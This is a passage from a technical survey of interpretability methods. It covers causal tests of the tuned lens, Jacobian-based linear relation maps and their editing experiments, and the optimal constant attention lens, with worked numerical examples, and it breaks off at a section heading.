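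The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens. Even the directions that hardly affected the lens influenced the model by at least about 0.002 bits, so the trend line in the plot is flat at the low end and then rises. An appendix plots the same comparison for all the model's layers.

### Stimulus-response alignment

The second property requires comparing two changes in probability distributions. Subtracting probabilities would treat a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 like a rise from 0.01 to 0.02, although the second doubles the token's probability. Belrose and colleagues therefore use Aitchison geometry, a set of tools from the statistics of proportions that works with ratios. In this geometry, subtracting an old distribution from a new one means dividing each token's new probability by its old one and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

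The stimulus is the Aitchison difference between the lens's outputs before and after an edit, and the response is the corresponding difference between the model's outputs. Stimulus-response alignment is the cosine between the two.

Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens and that an edit to the hidden state has these effects:

| | "Rome" | "Paris" | "Athens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens before the edit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
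| Lens after the edit | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Model before the edit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model after the edit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The lens's ratios of new to old probability are 0.5, 2 and 1. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give the stimulus (0.14, 0.57, 0.29). The model's ratios are 0.5, 1 and 4, which rescale to the response (0.09, 0.18, 0.73). An edit with no effect would give one third for each token.

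The cosine works with logarithms of these values. The rescaling only adds a constant to every logarithm, which the next step removes, so one can use the ratios directly. In base 2, the logarithms are (−1, 1, 0) for the stimulus and (−1, 0, 2) for the response. The next step subtracts a weighted average from each, with the model's probabilities before the edit as weights. Here the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the averages are −0.3 and −0.4. This leaves

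a = (−0.7, 1.3, 0.3) for the stimulus

b = (−0.6, 0.4, 2.4) for the response

The inner product uses the same weights:

⟨a, b⟩ = Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ = 0.252 + 0.156 + 0.072 = 0.48

The lengths of a and b, computed in the same way, are 0.90 and 0.92, so the alignment is 0.48 / (0.90 × 0.92), or about 0.58. "Rome" becomes less likely in both the lens's and the model's output, but a different token gains most in each. Belrose and colleagues say that two distributions move in the same direction when the inner product is positive, as it is here.

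Dividing by the lengths removes any difference in size. If each of the model's logarithms were a tenth of the lens's, the alignment would still be 1. A high value therefore shows that the lens predicts which tokens gain and lose relative to each other, but not that it predicts how large the changes are.

### Alignment in Pythia 160M

Belrose and colleagues measured alignment at each layer of Pythia 160M, a smaller model with 12 layers. They used causal basis extraction to find the ten most influential directions for the lens at that layer. They then applied a resampling ablation to all ten components together, one token at a time, and averaged the alignment over tokens.

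| | Test of the first property | Test of the second property |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Pythia 410M | Pythia 160M |
| Ablation | Mean | Resampling |
| Directions ablated | One at a time | The top ten together |
| Positions edited | All at once | One at a time |
| Quantity compared | Size of the change | Direction of the change |

Alignment rose with depth, as expected when fewer layers remain between the edit and the output. It was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

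The comparison between the two lenses varies both the lens and the edits to the hidden states, because each lens was tested with its own ten directions. The tuned lens may have predicted the model's responses better, or its directions may have produced responses that are easier to predict. Testing both lenses on the same edits would separate these explanations.

Some of the alignment could come from a general loss of confidence. Replacing the ten most influential components with values from an unrelated text removes evidence for the current prediction, which probably lowers the confidence of both the lens and the model. Suppose that both begin with 0.90 for "Rome" and 0.05 each for "Paris" and "Athens". After the edit, the lens gives 0.60 for "Rome", 0.27 for "Paris" and 0.13 for "Athens", while the model gives 0.60 for "Rome", 0.13 for "Paris" and 0.27 for "Athens". The alignment is 0.91,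 even though "Paris" gains more in the lens and "Athens" gains more in the model.

The weights make the measure less sensitive to the kind of change that most steering aims for. They come from the model's distribution before the edit, so a token that was very unlikely gets very little weight, even if the edit makes it the most likely token. Suppose the lens and the model both start with 0.666 for "Rome", 0.333 for "Paris" and 0.001 for "Athens". In the lens, the edit swaps the probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" and leaves "Athens" at 0.001. In the model, "Athens" rises to 0.506, "Paris" ends at 0.329 and "Rome" at 0.165. The alignment is 0.95, although the lens entirely misses the rise of "Athens". Belrose and colleagues introduced the weights to keep rare tokens from dominating the comparison, which is sensible for testing whether ablation has similar effects. Weights based on the distribution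 after the edit would be more informative for testing whether the lens can guide an edit towards a chosen unlikely token.

### Choosing what to edit with the lens

In an appendix to the same paper, Belrose and colleagues used the lens to choose an edit to try to make models produce less toxic text. A feed-forward network adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream, with weights that depend on the text. Following earlier work on GPT-2, they decoded each fixed vector into its top 30 tokens and had an online service score the list for toxicity. They then set the weights of the vectors with the highest scores to zero.

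In OPT-125M, the toxicity rate was 0.50 without edits. Removing twenty vectors lowered it to 0.43 when they were chosen with the logit lens and to 0.39 when they were chosen with the tuned lens. The tuned lens also did better with five and ten vectors. Perplexity hardly changed, rising from 27.66 to 27.73 with either lens at twenty vectors.

The result did not hold in the other four models tested (two Pythia models, GPT-2 Medium and a small GPT-Neo), where toxicity fell by no more than 2 per cent. In OPT-125M, the better readout led to a better choice of parts to remove. But the edit acted along vectors already in the model's weights, so it doesn't test the translator's own directions.

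### The effect of variance on the correlation

The correlation of 0.89 in Pythia 410M has a possible explanation that requires little agreement between lens and model. For a small edit δ, the KL divergence between the old and new output is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

in natural units, where G is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares this approximation with the actual divergence for small interventions on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and training objective, the median ratio between the two was 1.000.

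When the edit is a mean ablation, δ is the distance of the component along v from its average, multiplied by v. If the sensitivity doesn't depend much on the hidden state, then

influence(v) ≈ ½ × (variance along v) × (sensitivity to v)

The lens and the model can have entirely different sensitivities. The variance is the same for both, because both receive the same hidden states. If the variance differs enough between directions, it determines both rankings. In this example, which leaves out the factor ½, the lens is most sensitive to the directions that affect the model least:

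| Direction | Variance | Sensitivity of the lens | Sensitivity of the model | Influence on the lens | Influence on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The sensitivities have a rank correlation of −1, and the influences have a rank correlation of +1.

Differences in variance between directions could produce a correlation of 0.89 by themselves if they were large enough. Suppose the logarithms of the variance and of the two sensitivities are normally distributed across directions and independent of each other. The influences then have a rank correlation of 0.89 if the standard deviation of the log variance is about three times that of each log sensitivity. Such a spread is plausible in a transformer. In Pythia 12B, for example, two outlier dimensions that first appear at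 layer 4 dominate the covariance matrix of the hidden states.

Belrose and colleagues report the correlation without controlling for variance. A control could rank the directions by variance alone and test how well this ranking predicts influence on the model. It could also divide each influence by the variance along its direction and correlate the results.

How much the objection matters depends on the intended edit. For ablation, the measure should include variance, because deleting a component that hardly varies changes little. A researcher who steers by adding a fixed amount along a direction needs to know how sensitive the model is to that direction, which the ranking by influence can predict poorly. The objection is weaker against the alignment test, because the cosine ignores the size of both changes.

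### Directions that the lens misses

The search maximises influence on the lens, so it finds directions the lens relies on. The results can therefore reveal directions that matter only to the lens, but they are much less able to reveal directions that matter only to the model.

The full set of directions spans the whole hidden-state space, but a direction that only the model uses can be spread thinly over many of them. Suppose that ablating a direction m changes the model's output by 0.2 bits but has no influence on the lens's output, so no search will pick out m. If m is spread evenly over 100 of the low-ranked directions, each has a cosine of 0.1 with m. With equal variance in all directions and no other effects, ablating one of them has a hundredth of the influence of ablating m, because sensitivity scales with the square of the cosine. The plot would then show 100 directions with an influence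 of 0.002 bits each and none with 0.2 bits.

An influence of 0.002 bits is also about the minimum that Belrose and colleagues observed in Pythia 410M, so some directions that the lens ranks as nearly irrelevant have a measurable effect on the model. This isn't evidence that the lens misses something important, because the effect could have other causes, such as a general disturbance from editing every token.

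Searching for directions on the model and then testing them on the lens would address the gap. The definition of influence allows this, but the algorithm already takes a lot of compute and would then need much more, because every step of every search would have to run the model's remaining layers on the sampled text.

### Ablating every position at once

In the influence test, the lens's output at a position depends only on the ablation at that position, because the lens reads a single token's hidden state. The model's output also depends on the ablation of the same direction at earlier positions, because its later attention layers read those tokens too. The measured influence on the model therefore combines the effect of ablating the token's own hidden state with the effect of ablating those of earlier tokens.

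This can make a misleading direction appear sound. In the worked example, the model ignores c, but the lens relies on it because it predicts w, a value that arrives from an earlier token. If the model stores w at the earlier token along the same direction that holds c at the later one, ablating this direction at every token removes w too. The model's output then changes, so the direction counts as influential for both the lens and the model. Ablating it only at the later token would leave the model's output unchanged and expose the error.

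The absence of directions that affect the lens and not the model is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. A direction could affect only the lens at one token and still carry useful information elsewhere in the text. The alignment test avoids this problem because it edited one token at a time, but it used a different model and covered only the top ten directions.

Later work on ablation has encountered a similar difficulty. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes a direction from the residual stream at every layer to see how this changes a model's behaviour in a later turn of a conversation. The ablation also changes the model's initial answers, so the comparison includes only questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without it. The study also ablates a direction that had failed its validation checks. If removing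 that direction also changed the behaviour, the ablation would be disturbing the model in some general way. The low-ranked directions in the influence test are a partial equivalent of this control, because ablating them always changed the model's output, but only slightly.

### Orthogonal directions and features

Belrose and colleagues describe causal basis extraction as a way to identify influential features in neural networks. But an influential direction isn't always a feature, meaning a quantity that the network stores and uses, because ablating a direction can insert irrelevant information as well as delete relevant information.

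Suppose a hidden state has two independent entries. The variance of h₁ is 4, and the output's sensitivity to it is 1. The variance of h₂ is 1, and the output's sensitivity to it is 4. Again without the factor ½, ablating either entry has an influence of 4. However, the search would choose the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, which has a variance of 2.5, a sensitivity of 2.5 and an influence of 6.25. If both entries average zero, ablating the diagonal replaces h₂ with (h₂ − h₁)/2. This adds part of h₁'s larger fluctuations to the entry to which the output is more sensitive, so some of the influence comes from the disturbance that the edit adds.

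The choice also depends on the units of the hidden state. Suppose another network stores h₁ at half the size and doubles the weights that read it, leaving its outputs unchanged. Both entries now have variance 1 and sensitivity 4, and every direction has an influence of 4, so the diagonal has no advantage in the search. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* makes the general point that an invertible linear change of a hidden layer leaves all outputs unchanged if later weights compensate for it. A network's behaviour therefore does not determine which directions in a hidden layer are orthogonal, although the algorithm depends on orthogonality at every step. Comparing influences is still fair for the directions tested, because the lens and the model receive the same ablation at a given token.

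Most researchers who edit with a lens want to use the direction of a particular token or concept, and these directions are not orthogonal. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), twenty concept directions from a Jacobian lens had an average cosine of 0.50, so removing one from the hidden state also removed much of the others. The effect under study remained when the removal was restricted to what distinguished one concept from the other nineteen, which showed that it did not depend on this overlap. Causal basis extraction avoids overlap by design, but its directions need not correspond to any token. A token's lens direction is usually a mixture of many basis directions, and a good result for those doesn't guarantee that the mixture works equally well.

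Interventions on a represented property also involve a trade-off between changing that property thoroughly and leaving others alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues call these qualities completeness and selectivity in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, and score interventions by the harmonic mean of the two. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores 0.45, below the ordinary average of 0.6. Influence doesn't measure either quality separately. A direction can have a large influence because ablating it removes one important piece of information completely or because ablating it slightly damages many.

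### Small models and single directions

The main results come from models with 410 million and 160 million parameters, although Belrose and colleagues trained tuned lenses on models with up to 20 billion. The search takes more compute as the hidden state gets wider, so the test is hardest to run on the models of most practical interest. The published results don't show whether the correlation holds in much larger models.

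Ablating directions one at a time can also miss information that a model stores in several places. Suppose that two components always have the same value, either +1 or −1, and that the later layers use only the sign of their sum. Ablating either component changes the sum from ±2 to ±1 but leaves its sign, so the influence on the model is zero. Ablating both sets the sum to 0 and removes the information. The output of a lens that adds the two components would change after each single ablation, which might wrongly suggest that the lens relies on directions the model does not use. The alignment test partly avoids this problem by replacing ten directions together, but only if all copies of the information lie within those ten.

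### Later use of the algorithm

Two later works on related lenses propose using causal basis extraction in future work. *Attention Lens* (2023) trains lenses that decode the outputs of individual attention heads, and proposes using the algorithm to test whether these readouts match what the heads contribute to the model's predictions. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) repeats this proposal. The documentation of the *Tuned Lens* library covers training, evaluating, loading and plotting lenses, but its reference pages list no module for the causal tests.

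The two properties have had more influence than the algorithm. Li and Janson used both to measure causal faithfulness when comparing the tuned lens with their own lens, calling them magnitude correlation and direction similarity. They considered training the basis iteratively "expensive and unstable" and replaced it with an approximation that uses less compute, based on a singular value decomposition.

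## Affine maps for single relations, tested by editing the subject

A translator is fitted to the model's outputs, and its value for editing has to be tested afterwards. An affine map can also be built from the model's derivatives, which directly describe the effects of small edits. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) built such maps for 47 relations between a subject and an object, such as a musician and the instrument they play. It tested whether each map reproduced the model's answers and whether an edit computed from the map changed those answers as intended.

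### From a subject to an object

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is "Miles Davis" and the object, which the model should produce next, is "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token after some intermediate layer. Let o be the final-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model decodes its answer. With the rest of the prompt fixed, o depends only on s:

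o = F(s)

F includes the attention steps that carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt, whereas a translator's input and output belong to the same token. Near a particular subject's hidden state s₀, F is close to its tangent:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J₀(s − s₀)

Here J₀ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F at s₀. Hernandez and colleagues computed it for eight subjects of a relation and averaged:

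W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

The prompt for each of the eight musicians first listed the other seven as solved examples, which made the model more likely to answer with an instrument. If F is nearly linear for this relation, the W and b from these eight should also work for other musicians.

This procedure avoids omitted-variable bias because a derivative with respect to one hidden state holds the other tokens' hidden states at that layer fixed. The Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also averages derivatives, but over general text instead of over prompts for one relation.

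### The scaling factor

The average Jacobian underestimates how much the output differs between subjects. Hernandez and colleagues compared the actual change in F from one subject to another with the change that W predicts. The actual change was 2.5 times as large for the sport an athlete plays and 4.2 times as large for a country's capital. They therefore multiplied W by a constant β:

o ≈ βWs + b

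Most of the experiments used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For this model, setting β to 2.25 instead of 1 raised the average share of answers that the maps reproduced from 43 to 59 per cent.

A function that flattens out near the example subjects would produce such an underestimate. For example, tanh(x) rises from −0.96 at x = −2 to 0.96 at x = 2, an average slope of 0.48, but its slope at each of those points is only 0.07. Hernandez and colleagues cite normalisation as another reason to distrust the size of the predicted change, because the model rescales hidden states before using them.

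Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain how the underestimate affects the answers. They adjust the constant along with β, so that the map becomes

average of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

The term F(sᵢ) does not depend on the subject being read. If the other term is too small, the map gives much the same answer for every subject. A larger β gives more weight to what distinguishes Miles Davis from the eight examples.

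### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues define two scores. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the model have the same most likely token. This is a weaker standard than the tuned lens's training loss, which compares whole distributions. Causality is the share of edits that make the intended new object the model's most likely token.

To compute an edit, take a second subject, Cat Stevens, for whom the model answers "guitar". Call his hidden state s′ and the resulting final state o′. If the map is accurate for both musicians, then

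o = βWs + b

o′ = βWs′ + b

Subtracting removes the constant b and gives

s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Edits of this length turned out to be too weak, so Hernandez and colleagues left out the factor 1/β. They also replaced the inverse with a low-rank pseudoinverse W†, which gives the edit

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

The edit added Δs to the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" before the remaining layers ran. It succeeded if the model then answered "guitar".

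Without the factor 1/β, the edit is 2.25 times as long as the scaled map implies. Faithfulness and causality therefore use different scalings of W, and a high causality score is evidence that the edit has a good direction, but not that the map predicts the size of the edit's effect.

The pseudoinverse prevents small errors in W from dominating the edit. Suppose W multiplies one coordinate by 2 and another by 0.01, and o′ − o is (1, 0.1). The full inverse gives the edit (0.5, 10), which is almost entirely in the coordinate that W shrinks. A pseudoinverse of rank 1 keeps only the first coordinate and gives (0.5, 0). For the relation between musicians and their instruments in GPT-J, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the best rank was 198. As the rank increased, causality typically rose and then fell, while faithfulness levelled off.

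### Results on 47 relations

The dataset has more than 10,000 subject–object pairs. It covers 26 factual relations, 8 commonsense relations, 6 linguistic relations and 7 that reflect social bias, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, using only the pairs that each model answered correctly.

In GPT-J, average faithfulness was 0.59 and average causality 0.81. Faithfulness was above 0.6 for almost half of the relations.

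| Relation | Different objects in the dataset | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| City to country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

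The maps did worst on relations whose objects are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of dozens of companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. They suggest that the set of possible names may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

They compared faithfulness with four simpler methods: the logit lens, adding a constant vector to s, a linear regression on eight examples, and the same Jacobian method applied to the subject's initial vector. The Jacobian map from an intermediate layer did best in all four categories of relation. Its advantage over regression is weak evidence of how regression would do with ample data, because each example gives the regression only one input-output pair but gives the Jacobian method the derivatives in all 4,096 directions.

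The most demanding comparison for causality replaces s with s′, the model's actual hidden state for Cat Stevens. On selected relations, the computed edit succeeded about as often as this replacement at every layer tested. Replacing s with o′ or the unembedding vector for "guitar" succeeded less often, so the edit does more than insert the answer.

Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations, perhaps because an edit is an easier test. The edit doesn't depend on the constant b, and the model's own layers compute the answer afterwards, so a roughly correct hidden state can be enough. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximise causality.

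### The correlation between the two scores

Across relations, faithfulness and causality had a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-J, 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and 0.83 in LLaMA-13B. This suggests that relations with good readouts also tend to have good edits, but the correlations depend partly on the choice of settings. Hernandez and colleagues chose β to make the two scores agree as well as possible, and with β = 1 the correlation in GPT-J was only 0.58. When they chose the layer and rank to maximise faithfulness instead of causality, it was 0.74.

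The number of different objects in a relation may also affect both scores. The three relations with more than 200 objects have faithfulness of at most 0.14 and causality of at most 0.39. The four relations listed with two objects have faithfulness of at least 0.68 and causality of at least 0.94. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker pattern in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, where the average number of subjects per object had a rank correlation of 0.36 with faithfulness.

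Scoring by the first token can raise faithfulness too. For 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, the first token of OLMo-3-7B's answer is "University", so a map can often match the model without identifying the university. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) therefore compares its affine maps, fitted for single relations in four models, with a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. The maps' faithfulness was 33 to 37 percentage points higher than the baseline's.

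Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, prefer causality for a similar reason, since faithfulness can be high when a model often predicts the same token. They repeated the edits on OLMo models and GPT-J. In the OLMo models, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appear together in the training data. Relations that a model knows well are usually easy to edit, but the relation between stars and their constellations was an exception. OLMo-7B answered 84 per cent of these questions correctly, but causality was only 44 per cent, and the pairs appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

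### Readable but too late to edit

Causality often falls at an earlier layer than faithfulness, which Hernandez and colleagues attribute to attention. An edit after layer 15 does not change the subject's hidden states at earlier layers, and attention may already have copied "trumpet" from them to later tokens. The map can still decode the instrument from the subject's hidden state after layer 15, but editing that state has less effect on the answer. Replacing s with s′ also fails at similar layers, so the drop in causality is not necessarily caused by an error in the map.

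Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by editing the subject at all layers. The best layer for finding a direction still depended on its use. In Llama 2 7B, classification improved with directions from later layers, up to layer 19, while editing worked better with directions from earlier layers.

In a separate experiment, Hernandez and colleagues read facts that the model was not about to output. For example, they stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and let the model complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was correct 2 per cent of the time, while the relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the correct answer 54 per cent of the time. A fact can therefore be linearly readable from the subject even when the prompt leads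 the model to say something else.

### Side effects on other relations

Causality measures only whether the answer to the edited relation changes. An edit that changes Miles Davis's instrument to the guitar could also change his nationality and still count as a success. Hernandez and colleagues looked at some of the text GPT-J wrote after edits and found it fluent, but this was not a systematic test for side effects.

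In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied maps trained for one relation to the subjects of other relations, and several pairings had a faithfulness above 0.7. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country something belongs to, rather than distinct relations.

Rohweder and colleagues found a similar overlap in maps built from derivatives. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and combined the constant of the capital map with the matrix term of the largest-city map. The combination gave the capital for 12 countries, as many as the original capital map. The reverse combination gave the largest city for 8, compared with 12 for the original largest-city map. The constant alone gave no correct answers. This suggests that the constant largely determines which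 relation the map computes, while the matrix supplies information about the subject that both relations use.

The constant cancels in the calculation of an edit, which leaves the matrix and the difference o′ − o. An edit meant to change a country's capital could therefore also change its largest city. Neither group tested this by editing a model.

### Maps from derivatives and maps from training

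These edits succeed, but a tuned lens might not guide edits equally well. W is computed from derivatives, so it describes the effect of small edits by construction, at least near the eight examples. The experiment tests whether it also describes the effect of large edits and edits to other subjects. A tuned lens translator is not computed from derivatives, and it must work on all kinds of text, while W and b apply to one relation in prompts of nearly the same form.

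Chanin and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly. They inverted relation maps to obtain a direction for each object, such as "located in France", and trained a linear classifier (a support vector machine) for the same objects. They edited by subtracting the old object's direction and adding the new one's. They counted an edit as successful if the new object became more likely than the old one, an easier standard than making it the top answer.

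| Direction | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: causality | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted relation map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Trained classifier | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average hidden state | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These figures are averages over relations. When Chanin and colleagues counted every example equally, the inverted maps and the classifiers were about equally accurate on GPT-J, but edits with the inverted maps succeeded 13 to 17 percentage points more often than edits with the classifiers in each of five random splits of the data. Two sets of directions can therefore classify almost equally well but differ considerably in how often their edits succeed.

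Training may not fully explain this difference. The classifier's weights are a filter, and Chanin and colleagues edited along them without converting them to a pattern. The edits also differed in length. All directions had length one, so the difference between two of them has length 1.41 if they are at right angles but only 0.32 if their cosine is 0.95. Average hidden states tend to share a large component, which may have made the edits based on them too short.

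More recent studies find that trained maps can read relations that the Jacobian method misses. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports linear encoding where Hernandez and colleagues had found none, and attributes the difference to using more examples per relation and a different training objective. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used the KL divergence to train a linear probe to match a model's answers to questions about a sentence, such as its tense. In models of 2 and 8 billion parameters, the probe reproduced the answers about tense and truthfulness well, but the Jacobian map came close to the probe only for truthfulness. They also criticise the Jacobian map as slow to compute and sensitive to the choice of β.

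Valer and colleagues train their probe with a loss similar to the tuned lens's. Two things could explain why its readouts are better than those of the Jacobian estimate. The estimate may be too crude, since it uses few examples and, in this comparison, a different prompt. Or the probe may rely on correlations in the hidden states that the model does not use to answer. Editing along the probe's directions would help distinguish these explanations, but Valer and colleagues leave steering to future work.

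## A retest against a lens built from the model's own layers

The 2023 causal tests compared the tuned lens only with the logit lens. A year later, Li and Janson used a new kind of ablation to build a lens that keeps part of the model's remaining computation instead of replacing all of it with an affine map. On GPT-2, this lens predicted the model's output better than the tuned lens did, and its responses to edits were closer to the model's.

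### Optimal ablation

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that costs the model least. The component can be a single direction, an attention head or a whole layer. Write M(x) for the model's output distribution on a text x, and M(x, a) for its output when the constant a replaces the component's output. The optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimises

average over x of KL( M(x) ‖ M(x, a) )

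Suppose a component is 10 on the one text in ten that is in French and 0 on the rest, and later layers process a text as French whenever the value is above 0.5. The component's average is 1, so mean ablation makes the model process every text as French. Setting the component to 0 instead causes errors only on the French texts.

The mean and the optimal constant delete the same information, because neither depends on the text. The mean does extra damage through spoofing, the insertion of false or conflicting information. Li and Janson prove that no replacement unrelated to the text does less damage than the optimal constant. The damage from a randomly drawn value is an average of the damage from different constants, so it cannot be less than the damage from the best one. The optimal constant equals the mean if the later computation is linear in the component and the loss is squared error.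 No formula gives the optimal constant in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Spoofing accounts for much of the damage that standard ablations cause. In GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", optimal ablation of the median component did 33 per cent as much damage as mean ablation and 18 per cent as much as resampling. Belrose and colleagues used mean and resampling ablation in their causal tests, so some of the influence they measured may also come from information that the ablations inserted. The share could be different in their tests, however, because they ablated directions rather than whole components.

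### The optimal constant attention lens

The optimal constant attention (OCA) lens applies this idea to every attention layer above the hidden state being read. At the last token of the text, a trained constant aₖ replaces the attention output of each later layer k. The feed-forward networks, also called MLPs, keep running with the model's own weights. Starting from the hidden state h, each remaining layer computes

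m = h + aₖ

new h = m + MLPₖ(m)

The model's final normalisation and unembedding then turn the result into a distribution. Li and Janson train all the constants for one starting layer together to minimise the KL divergence from the model's own output. This is the tuned lens's objective, applied to the last token.

The logit lens fits the same scheme, as a zero ablation of all later layers. The first of the two corrections that lead to the tuned lens adds a single trained constant to the hidden state before the logit lens is applied. This amounts to an optimal ablation of everything the later layers would have added. The OCA lens ablates only attention, the one part of a layer that moves information between tokens.

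The OCA lens has far fewer trained parameters than a translator. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 entries, so a translator with a full matrix has about 2.56 million parameters at any layer. After layer 35, the OCA lens needs 13 constants of 1,600 entries, or 20,800 parameters. But it also runs 13 feed-forward networks, whose matrices hold about 266 million fixed weights, so reading a hidden state takes much more computation than the translator's single matrix multiplication. Both lenses take about as long to train, three to five hours on a single GPU.

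### What constants cannot learn

The OCA lens can represent nonlinear steps that no affine map can. In the example where the later layers compute y = h³, the lens would return exactly h³ if feed-forward networks computed the cube.

On the other hand, the OCA lens cannot learn to predict what attention will add. In the worked example with s, c and w, a translator uses c to predict w, which arrives from an earlier token. The OCA lens must replace w with a constant. The best constant is 0, which leaves the map 2s. This map predicts less accurately, but it gives the correct effect of every edit to s or c.

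The OCA lens can still mispredict the effect of an edit in a transformer, because the last token's hidden state also helps determine what later attention layers fetch. In "Miles Davis plays the", an edit to the state at "the" could change the fact being looked up from his instrument to his birthplace. Later attention would then copy different information from the earlier tokens, which would affect the answer. The OCA lens holds those attention outputs constant, so it misses this effect. A translator can capture some of it on average, because its matrix is fitted to outputs that include attention's contribution. The OCA lens's construction alone therefore did not guarantee its better causal scores.

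### A shortcut to a causal basis

To find directions to ablate in GPT-2-XL, causal basis extraction would need 1,600 searches per layer, or about 77,000 in all. Li and Janson replaced these searches with one singular value decomposition per layer. If W is the translator's matrix and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, they decompose

WΣ^(1/2) = USVᵀ

Here Σ^(1/2) is the matrix square root of Σ, the columns of U and V are orthonormal, and S holds the singular values. An ordinary hidden state can be written as the mean plus Σ^(1/2)z, where the entries of z are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The columns of V are therefore directions in z, ranked by how much ordinary variation along them changes the translator's output. Multiplying a column v of V by Σ^(1/2) turns it into a direction in hidden-state space.

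These directions are patterns rather than filters. Rearranging the decomposition gives ΣWᵀu = σΣ^(1/2)v, where u is the column of U paired with v and σ is their singular value. The left side is the covariance-weighted pattern for reading the translator's output along u.

For the example translator with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and variances of 4 and 1, the decomposition gives the directions (0.96, 0.30) and (−0.78, 0.63). Their cosine is −0.56, so they are not at right angles, unlike the directions from causal basis extraction.

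The shortcut also ranks directions by a different measure, the change in the translated hidden state, whereas influence is the change in the output distribution. A direction can therefore rank high in the decomposition even if the final normalisation and the unembedding remove most of its effect.

The OCA lens has no matrix W to decompose. Li and Janson trained a linear map to approximate the lens and took the basis from that map's weights.

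### Results on GPT-2

In GPT-2-XL, the prediction loss of the OCA lens drops below 0.01 around layer 35. The tuned lens does not reach that value even at the last layer. The OCA lens also has a lower loss than the tuned lens on GPT-2 small, medium and large.

The tuned lens's loss at the last layer may be due to poor training. An identity translator has exactly zero loss on the final hidden state, so if the comparison ends there, the remaining loss comes from training and not from the limits of an affine map. If it ends one layer earlier, the affine form could be responsible, because the translator still has to imitate one feed-forward network. Poor training could also make the translator respond less accurately to edits, which would exaggerate the OCA lens's advantage in the causal tests.

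For the main causal test, Li and Janson drew one vector at random from a lens's basis and applied mean ablation to the last token's hidden state along it. They computed two scores:

- Magnitude correlation is the correlation, across edits, between the average change in the lens's output and the average change in the model's, both measured by KL divergence.
- Direction similarity is the average agreement between the two changes in Aitchison geometry, as in stimulus-response alignment.

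Both scores run from −1 to 1. The OCA lens scored higher on both at every layer.

The OCA lens also did better than the tuned lens on a task where the model's final answer is often worse than its intermediate ones. When a prompt contains examples with false labels, a model may form the right answer in early layers and then follow the examples in later ones. Li and Janson took 2,000 samples from each of 15 text classification datasets and compared each lens's accuracy at its best layer with the accuracy of GPT-2-XL's output. With false examples in the prompt, the OCA lens improved on the model's output by more than the tuned lens did on 11 datasets. With true examples, it did so on 12. On a dataset of Wikipedia topics with false examples, the gain was 28.8 percentage points, against 19.2 for the tuned lens. These results concern reading predictions from the model rather than intervening on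 it, but they fit the design of the OCA lens, which cuts off the attention layers that could carry the false labels forward.

### Directions that anticipate attention

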